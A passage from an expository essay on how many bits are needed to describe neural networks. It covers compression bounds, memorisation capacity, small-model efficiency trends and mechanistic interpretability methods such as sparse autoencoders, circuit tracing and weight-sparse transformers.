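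The paper's toy example has 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, which makes ten requirements. From any starting point, adjusting the numbers along ten random directions is almost always enough to meet all ten. In a more realistic test, a network with 199,210 weights learned to recognise handwritten digits, and adjusting the weights along about 750 directions was enough to reach 90% of its normal accuracy. At 16 bits per number, those adjustments take about 12,000 bits to store, compared with 3.2 million for the full set of weights.

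In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of adjusting every weight. But $\theta_0$ in that experiment was the pretrained model, which can't be regenerated from a seed, so the 200 numbers describe only what the task added to it.

By this method, networks need very few directions when a short law describes the system they model. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applied the method to networks that learn to solve a differential equation. Training along ten random directions was enough to match the full network's final loss, although it took longer.

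The measured figure depends on the training method as well as the problem. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (October 2026) notes that the optimiser may fail to find a solution that exists in a random subspace, and that settings such as the learning rate can change the result. In its experiments on small networks, pruning followed by further training often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than training in a random subspace did. The positions of the remaining weights in a pruned network must also be recorded, so the difference in bits is probably smaller. Still, pruning can keep the weights that matter for the problem, while a random subspace is chosen without regard to it.

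### What a short description guarantees

A network that can be compressed to a few bits, and still fits its training data, is unlikely to have fitted them by luck. Suppose a network's description takes $L$ bits in a code that the researchers fixed before seeing the data, and that $n$ independent examples each give an error between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

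The argument again relies on counting. For any one network, the chance of performing much better on $n$ examples than it would in general falls exponentially with $n$. Few networks have short descriptions, so there are few chances for one of them to look good by luck. With a million bits and ten million examples, the last term is about 0.19. With 100 million bits it is about 1.9, and since no error can exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing.

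Uncompressed language models have far too many bits to give useful generalization bounds. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first useful bounds for language models by combining random directions with a second, nonlinear way of compressing the weights. Neither method worked as well alone. The bounds covered networks with over 800 million parameters and improved as the networks grew. The larger networks learned more compressed representations of the data, which is another reason not to measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

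The compressed networks were not accurate models of English, however. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the 2023 bounds were useful only for compressed versions of the early language model GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counts each token, rather than each document, as an example, which makes $n$ much larger. This requires a different proof, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it gives useful bounds for much less heavily compressed networks of up to 70 billion parameters.

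The larger $n$ allows a larger $L$, so the newer bounds don't mean that anyone has found a short description of a good language model. A vacuous bound doesn't rule out a short description either, since $L$ is only the length of the best description the researchers could find.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Researchers can measure how much a network holds by filling it with data of known size. For their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people. A program gave each person a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a pronoun, all drawn at random. Apart from the name, these facts take about 47.6 bits per person. The program wrote them up as short biographies with varied wording, and each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

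The measurement only works if the data are random. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a lower bound for one fixed dataset is impossible, because the designer could build the whole dataset into the network's architecture. With random data, the counting argument applies, so the weights need at least $N\log_2 T$ bits to perfectly recall $N$ independent facts that each have $T$ possible values. Their theorem extends this to imperfect recall and to networks that also have to learn the names.

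Networks with between one million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of these facts per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth, width and most details of the architecture hardly affected how much they stored. Networks that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a network with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

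Morris and colleagues trained networks on random data, which contains no facts or grammar. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens, chosen independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits and a sequence takes 704. After training, they calculated how many bits the sequences would take using the network's predictions and subtracted that from the original total. The difference is how much the network had memorised. As they increased the number of sequences, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

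The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of an exact sequence that the network can help to reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and facts, although their networks had to connect each fact to the right person across many different wordings and also learn the sentences themselves, which their count leaves out. The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences each, so a network trained on a dataset of 100,000 sequences processed each one about 20,000 times.

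Both figures can change with the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but used random labels and another family of small transformers. It found only about 0.78 bits per parameter, which it describes as the amount stored rather than the most the architecture could hold. Morris and colleagues likewise call their measurements lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

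All the figures are far below the number of bits in the weights. When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit weights, the amount memorised rose by only 9%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 2's seven billion parameters would hold about 3 GB, although its weights take up 14 GB. Using 14 GB as the model's size therefore probably overstates what it learned several times over.

Even the 3 GB may not all be structure. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks first memorised individual passages. Their predictions of new text started to improve only when the dataset outgrew their capacity, perhaps because they then had to save space by sharing information between passages. A network can therefore fill its weights with accidental details simply because it has room for them.

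### Newer small models and older large ones

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. The small network can learn from the probabilities the larger one assigns to every possible next word, which carry more information than the single word that came next in the text. It can also learn from worked answers that the larger network generates.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the second method to make a network with 32 billion parameters from its model R1, which has 671 billion, a reduction of about 95%. The smaller network scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, a moderate drop of about nine points from R1. Figures collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation, show that Qwen2.5, an ordinary model of the same size from four months earlier, scored 47%. Qwen2.5's weights could evidently have held more ability than its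 training gave them.

Many small models, distilled or not, now match older large ones. The following scores also come from Epoch AI. Random guessing would score 25%. The size given for GPT-4 is an estimate.

| Model | Date | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% |
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 33% |
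| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% |

Phi-3 Medium matched GPT-4 on this test with less than 1% of the parameters. According to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched the overall leaders of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

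Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the trend. They trained a series of reference networks and fitted a curve, $S = f(N)$, that gives the test score expected from a reference network with $N$ parameters. If another model has $N_M$ parameters and scores $S_M$, its capability density is

$$\rho = \frac{f^{-1}(S_M)}{N_M}$$

A density of 2 means a model from the reference series would need twice as many parameters to reach the same score. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release.

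The exact rate is uncertain. The reference networks had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so comparisons with larger models rely on extrapolation, and the paper says that other tests and reference models would change the result. Tsinghua University notes that the same team developed MiniCPM. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the cost of reaching a given score instead of parameter count, estimates that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year, compared with about twelve times for a doubling every 3.3 months.

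At this rate, ten doublings would take less than three years and shrink a network from seven billion parameters to seven million, and another ten would leave seven thousand. The trend must stop at some size for each level of ability, but the data so far do not show where.

Some of the reduction in size also comes from using more computing time. Many of the newer models, including the small network distilled from R1, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A network that works out an answer in many steps doesn't need to store as many answers in advance. Looping similarly reduced the size of the network in the rule 54 experiment but increased its computing time.

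Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from. The failures seen by 2024 mostly showed the limits of those methods rather than how small the networks could be made. Within months, networks of the smaller size that had been trained differently were doing as well as the larger ones.

### Facts and skills

A short rule can be enough for a skill such as multiplication, but no short rule gives people's birthdays. Better training should therefore reduce the size needed for reasoning much more than the size needed for recalling facts.

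Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The release date made almost no difference. Li compared this with other tests by estimating how fast scores rose from 2023 to 2026 among models of equal size:

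| Test | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 0.1 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 points |

If networks had become denser in obscure facts as fast as the densing law predicts, the first figure would have been about 1.3 points. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it agrees with Li's result.

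The paper calls for some caution because a coding agent did most of the work, including the writing, under Li's direction. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the first version's code. They found that a scoring rule contradicted the paper's description and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these problems cut the estimated sizes of the largest closed models from around ten trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet estimate such sizes reliably, and later revised the paper. But the flat trend over time remained in every check the two researchers made, including when they controlled for the developer and when they removed the open models that Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty.

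This is good evidence that training methods have improved reasoning per parameter much faster than factual recall, but weaker evidence that factual recall has reached a limit. Li attributes the flat trend to the minimum number of bits that each fact requires. That minimum is real, but a network that stores two bits of facts in a 16-bit weight uses far more bits than that.

Obscure facts may also be missing because the networks seldom saw them. For well-known institutions and places, the models in Li's study recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, and Li attributes this to how rarely texts mention the year. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large effect of this kind when they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much worthless text and showed each useful fact 100 times. The networks stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless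 text. When a special marker preceded each useful biography, the worthless text only halved the amount stored.

That change made the networks hold about ten times as many useful facts without adding parameters. The flat trend could therefore partly reflect what developers train for. Higher scores on science questions help sell a model, while few customers ask about obscure facts, such as when a small museum opened.

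### Moving the facts out of the network

A developer can also make a network smaller by moving facts out of it and into a database or a collection of documents that it searches. But the model is everything needed to answer the questions, so its size includes the database or documents.

The whole system may even grow. The invented biographies make the comparison easy, because the information in them has a known size. For one person, leaving out the name:

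| Where the facts are | Bits per person |
|---|---|
| A table of compact codes | 48 |
| 8-bit weights | About 190 |
| 16-bit weights | About 380 |
| Ordinary English sentences | About 2,600 |

The figures for weights assume two bits of knowledge per parameter. The last row is for a biography of about 330 characters at eight bits each. A network that looks people up in a folder of such biographies would be small, but the folder would take about seven times as much space as 16-bit weights holding the same facts. Compressing the text would reduce the difference. The compact table would shrink the system to about an eighth the size of the 16-bit weights, not counting the shared lists that match each code to a city or employer. It can't average less than 48 bits per person, because the facts are random.

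If the questions don't depend on these facts, the model can leave out the store, and only the network counts towards its size. It is unclear how small that network could be. To use a library, it has to interpret the question, select what to look up and recognise a relevant answer, which takes a lot of knowledge about words and the world. Small models with high reasoning scores show that this part can be much smaller than people thought in 2023, but their weights still contain many facts, and nobody has a reliable way to count how many bits are used for facts and how many for reasoning.

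## How long an accurate explanation of a trained network is

Pruning and distillation make a network smaller without revealing how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse engineer neural networks to find the procedure that the weights carry out. If that procedure is short, writing it down gives a short model that predicts as well as the network. The length of an explanation, like the size of the weights, is only an upper bound on how large an accurate model has to be.

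### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known successful explanation of a trained network concerns a small transformer that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to take two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

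The network's dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, or 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each. A plain list of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, so the network is some 40 times larger than the list.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. Choose a whole number $k$, called a frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network's first layer turns the input $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. With $k = 1$, this places the numbers around a circle like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the middle layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

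$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct answer, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, while the correct answer's is 5.

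This procedure fits in one line of Python. With the five frequencies and their strengths, it takes well under 1,000 bits, while the weights take 3.6 million.

To check the explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and the network's error fell to about a fifth of its previous value. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing all the other frequencies improved them, so the part of the network that the explanation leaves out was making the predictions slightly worse.

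An even shorter program, `(a+b)%113`, gives the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would call it behaviourally faithful because its outputs match the network's. The trigonometric procedure also matches the network's intermediate steps, which they call explanatory faithfulness. A model that only has to predict sums can ignore those steps, so an explanation of a network may have to be longer than a model of what the network learned.

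The steps also vary between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that outputs its answers as images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, that transformers used far fewer, and that changing the training settings led to different circuits.

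This case was favourable because the researchers already knew the rule the network had to learn. Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis still took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits, and larger ones, for much harder tasks.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An explanation can sound right and still leave something out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a strict test of an explanation, using it to prove how accurate the network is. Someone who knows nothing about a network has to run it on every input to establish its accuracy, but someone who understands it should be able to skip most of that work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test works for explanations obtained by any method.

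Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. How they work can be explained in a sentence or two. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The network then outputs the number with the most weight.

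They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. These are four of them:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95% | 16,000 |
| How attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70% | 8,000 |
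| The same, with attention reduced to its main component | 4 million | 68% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the free values that a full description of the network's behaviour would still need if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Each network has about 8,300 weights, so even the last proof leaves about half that many free values.

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because of small errors. In these networks, the attention between two numbers depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it, a component about 620 times larger than the next one. But the network calculates attention by multiplying several matrices, each with small irregularities. Multiplying the matrices in full shows that the irregularities barely matter, but it takes many operations. A shorter proof has to assume that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way, so its limit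 on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. For comparison, the sum of 100 errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually has a magnitude of around 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100.

Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They call these errors structureless and think the errors may cause problems in practice, although they studied only one-layer networks.

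This is a serious problem for proofs but less of a problem for short models. Someone who only wants to predict what the network will do can assume that the errors mostly cancel and test that assumption on examples. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Their measure of length also counts arithmetic operations, and a short program can perform many of them.

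### Many rules of thumb for one sum

Language models also learn to add, though their training data isn't designed to teach them one rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It concentrates on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters and treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

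To find the parts of the network that matter, they ran the model on one arithmetic problem, replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to answer correctly, for a total of about 3,200 neurons per operation.

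Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even, or when one of the numbers in the problem falls in a certain range. Many of these neurons each make the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and no single rule determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they could fit 91% of the important neurons into their categories.

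They tested the account by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums to which that type applied, and by less on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they found that the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign of the switch from memorising to a general method that Nanda and colleagues saw.

A list of these rules is much longer than the shortest model of addition, which takes under 100 bits. If each rule takes 40 bits to state, 3,200 of them take about 128,000 bits, and they cover only one operation and a limited range of numbers. That is still far less than the five million bits needed to list all the sums up to 1,000, so the network has compressed arithmetic to some extent.

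The length of an explanation can therefore reflect the network more than the system it models. Finding 3,200 rules of thumb inside Llama3-8B doesn't show that addition is complicated, because we already know a short rule for addition. For language or biology, no one knows whether a short rule exists, so the same finding could be mistaken for evidence that the subject itself is complicated.

The list might also be longer than it needs to be. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic from patterns they could recognise, and they warn that this imposes human categories on the network. Some of the rules might combine into something closer to an algorithm. For example, if one group of neurons narrows the answer to between 150 and 180, and another narrows it to numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are left.

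### Dictionaries of features

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to explain neuron by neuron. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover the concepts from these combinations.

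Let $x$ be the activations of one layer, the list of numbers it produces for a token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and a decoder uses $f$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

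The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty for nonzero entries in $f$, so only a few entries are active for any one token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to one layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million features. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much compute. Removing what the explanation left out had improved the modular-addition network's predictions, but it made GPT-4's considerably worse, so some of what the autoencoder missed was useful for prediction.

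The dictionary is also very long. If a layer's activations are a list of 10,000 numbers, an autoencoder with 16 million features has 320 billion parameters, more than many complete language models. Naming the 32 features active on a single token takes less than 800 bits, but this short description is useful only to someone who already has the dictionary.

Larger dictionaries of features reduce the error slowly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studied numerical representations of scientific abstracts, found that the error falls as a power of the number of features, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18, so halving the error requires about 50 to 320 times as many features.

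The error may not fall to zero however many features there are. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses this formula for a dictionary of $n$ features, of which $k$ are active at a time:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The term $B(k)$ does not depend on $n$, so it is a floor that no dictionary can go below without using more active features. The OpenAI researchers first fitted their results without this term, and added it when they saw the improvement level off with wider dictionaries.

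Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a layer's activations. Using a weighted sum of the original activations, they could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. The remaining half of the error may differ in kind, and better ways of choosing the active features hardly reduced it.

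A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the ones the network uses. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, each from several random starting points, and compared the features they found. With about 32 active features, the reconstructions captured between 84% and 96% of the variation in the activations. But agreement between runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, where 1 means that two runs found the same features, and the method with the most accurate reconstruction had the lowest agreement. A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommends reporting reconstruction, meaning and the effect on the network's predictions separately.

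### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a method for following those steps and tests it on an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's blocks of neurons with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict what a block will output. For each prompt, it produces a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the next word. Each link shows how strongly one feature affects another.

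The transcoder makes errors too, so the method adds nodes that supply whatever it missed and keep the calculation exact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on the prompt in question, because another prompt needs different corrections. These corrections work like the random part of a two-part code. The graphs are also large. That paper kept up to 7,500 features for each prompt before removing the least important ones for display.

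*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of the influence inside the network passes through the corrections. In the best of the four designs it compared, 90% of the influence on a typical node came from nodes other than corrections, but only 62% of the influence from the prompt to the answer followed paths with no corrections. The influence of corrections accumulates over a long path. If 90% of the influence at each of five steps comes from other nodes, and the steps are independent, only 59% gets through all five without a correction.

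*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two other gaps in circuit tracing. The method doesn't fully explain why attention moves information from one word to another. The links between features are also too noisy to read directly from the weights, so researchers have to work out a new graph for every prompt. These graphs may explain many individual answers without adding up to a model of the whole network.

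Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, replicated and extended the method. Interpreting the graphs is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the features, and tests this on one model and 15 reference graphs. This saves labour but does not change the corrections. The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* argues that improved autoencoders and transcoders have made features easier to interpret but have not explained the error, which it says "might even be irreducible".

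### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for a set of components that add up to the network's weights:

$$\theta^* = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of trained weights, and each $P_c$ is a list of the same length. The weights can be written as such a sum in many ways. The paper defines the network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour per data point. In practice, the components are trained to be simple, with only a few necessary for any one input.

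Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to measuring explanations in bits. But the description of each data point can be short even if the full set of components is very large, as with the 16 million features. Measuring the size of the model would also require counting the bits needed to state every component.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied a later version to a language model. This version tests a decomposition by removing supposedly unnecessary components in the combinations that do the most damage. The paper reports components with specific, interpretable roles and gives an example of changing the model's behaviour by editing its weights by hand. Attention layers are designed as sets of units called heads, but the components in these layers typically spread across several heads, so a head-by-head explanation would have to describe the same mechanism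 in several pieces.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided part of the problem by training networks that should be easier to analyze. They trained the networks to continue Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

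They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary networks with equal overall accuracy. The circuit that closes a quotation with the matching mark has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and attention copies that record to the end of the quoted text.

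Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the network treat a nested list as a single list. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

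But even these small circuits have many connections to the rest of the network. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their account have another 1,217. Each circuit also took roughly a day of a researcher's time.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The extra computation suggests that the world's structure does not consist only of sparse connections. If it did, one might expect that limiting a network to sparse connections would help it learn, or at least add little computation. But part of the extra computation comes from hardware built for dense matrices and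 from a training method that leaves many neurons unused.

The extra computing a sparse network needs does not lengthen its description. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, in addition to its value, and the zeros need no further description. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was both more accurate and easier to interpret. Its description is only slightly longer, because the number of bits needed to locate a weight grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

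Explaining existing networks this way is still at an early stage. Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. They then changed a sparse network's record of which quotation mark had been used, and the ordinary network became more likely to output the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The same weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

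### Learned complexity or the wrong units

All these methods leave part of the network unexplained. That part may be real complexity that the network learned from its data, such as many rare facts and exceptions. Gao and colleagues allow for this, writing that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Alternatively, the unexplained part might be small if researchers described the network in the right units.

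The error falls slowly as dictionaries grow, and GPT-4's predictions get worse when the remainder is missing. Both effects fit the first reading, since a long tail of rarer concepts would produce them, but a bad choice of units could produce them too. If a network represents a quantity such as an angle by a position on a curve, a dictionary of separate directions can only approximate it piece by piece, and will need more and more features to make the approximation more accurate.

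The evidence for the second reading is more specific. Autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different features, which we would not expect if they were finding the network's own units. Half of their error follows a simple formula, which would not happen if the error were a collection of unrelated exceptions. The components of attention cross boundaries that researchers used to take for granted. There is also a precedent in modular addition, where a neuron's responses to all 12,769 pairs look like a large table of numbers, but a handful of values describe most of them when they are written as waves.

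Still, an accurate explanation of a language model might be long even in the right units. Better units might remove the part of the error that follows a formula but leave millions of independent facts that the explanation would have to include.

Experimenters could separate the readings by using data of known complexity. They could write a program that generates text from a short set of rules and a chosen number of random facts, like those in the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li. They would train one network on the rules alone and others with increasing numbers of facts. Researchers who had not seen the program would then explain each network to the same precision and count all the bits in the explanation, including the dictionary and any corrections. If the units are good, the explanation should be short for the network without facts and grow by about one bit for every bit of fact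 a network has learned. If the explanation is long even without facts, the units are probably wrong.

Another possibility is that the network learned thousands of rules of thumb instead of the short, general rules, as Llama3-8B did for arithmetic. The experimenters could check by testing the network far outside the range of its training data. A network that uses the general rules should still work there, while one that uses rules of thumb would probably fail. A method that passed this experiment would give more meaningful figures for a real language model than any available so far.

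*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests a test for networks that already exist. When autoencoders get larger, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and it is unclear whether the splitting would ever stop. The theory assumes that a network has a fixed stock of basic concepts, and that an autoencoder too small to hold them all learns some misleading substitutes, much as someone with a tiny vocabulary might invent the word "sidewalktree" for two things often seen together. If the theory is right, the broad feature should return once the autoencoder is large enough. Larger autoencoders should also recover more of the basic concepts, starting with the most common, and researchers could then estimate how many there are. If features only go on splitting as autoencoders grow, their features are probably the wrong units.

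Finding new units that gave a much shorter explanation of a language model trained on ordinary text, at the same precision and with everything counted in the length, would show that the extra length of the old explanations came from their units. Repeated failure to find such units would make it more likely that the model itself is complex, but would not prove it.

### The assumption that good explanations exist

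Researchers who keep looking for better units assume that such units exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form states that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, if the intelligence belongs to a suitable class, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the weak form is true, but they don't argue for either form.

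The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a network uses but no human could learn. They distinguish these from unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort and a good explanation. The part of a network that remains unexplained could contain either kind, or both, and we cannot tell which from the size of the error.

They also argue that every method of studying a network relies on assumptions. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network's concepts are directions in its activations and that only a few are active at a time. Whether an explanation is good enough depends on the precision required. Five frequencies are enough to predict every sum in Nanda and colleagues' network, but reproducing its exact scores would take a longer description.

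Explanatory optimism allows explanations to be long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let people use unlimited time, external memory and other tools, so a billion-bit explanation could satisfy even its strong form if people could understand all of the parts. They connect understanding with compression, but a network can compress its data a great deal and still need a very long description.

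## The same system modelled in different ways

Researchers who explain neural networks hope that better units will shorten their explanations. Scientists have already modelled some other systems using several sets of concepts, so we can compare the sizes of those models directly. A fair comparison keeps the questions and the precision the same and takes computing time into account.

### A gas

A litre of air at room temperature and normal pressure contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. A full description in terms of particles gives three coordinates and three components of velocity for each molecule. At 30 bits per number, that takes about $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ bits. The ideal gas law describes the same litre with four quantities:

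$$PV = NkT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $N$ the number of molecules and $T$ the temperature, while $k$ is a constant that is the same for every gas. Any three of the quantities determine the fourth. For air at 27 °C, the law gives the pressure to about 0.01% at one atmosphere and to better than 1% at 100 atmospheres, but at 300 atmospheres it is wrong by about 10%. The van der Waals equation reduces that last error to a few percent by adding two constants for each gas, $a$ for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space they take up:

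$$\left(P + \frac{aN^2}{V^2}\right)(V - Nb) = NkT$$

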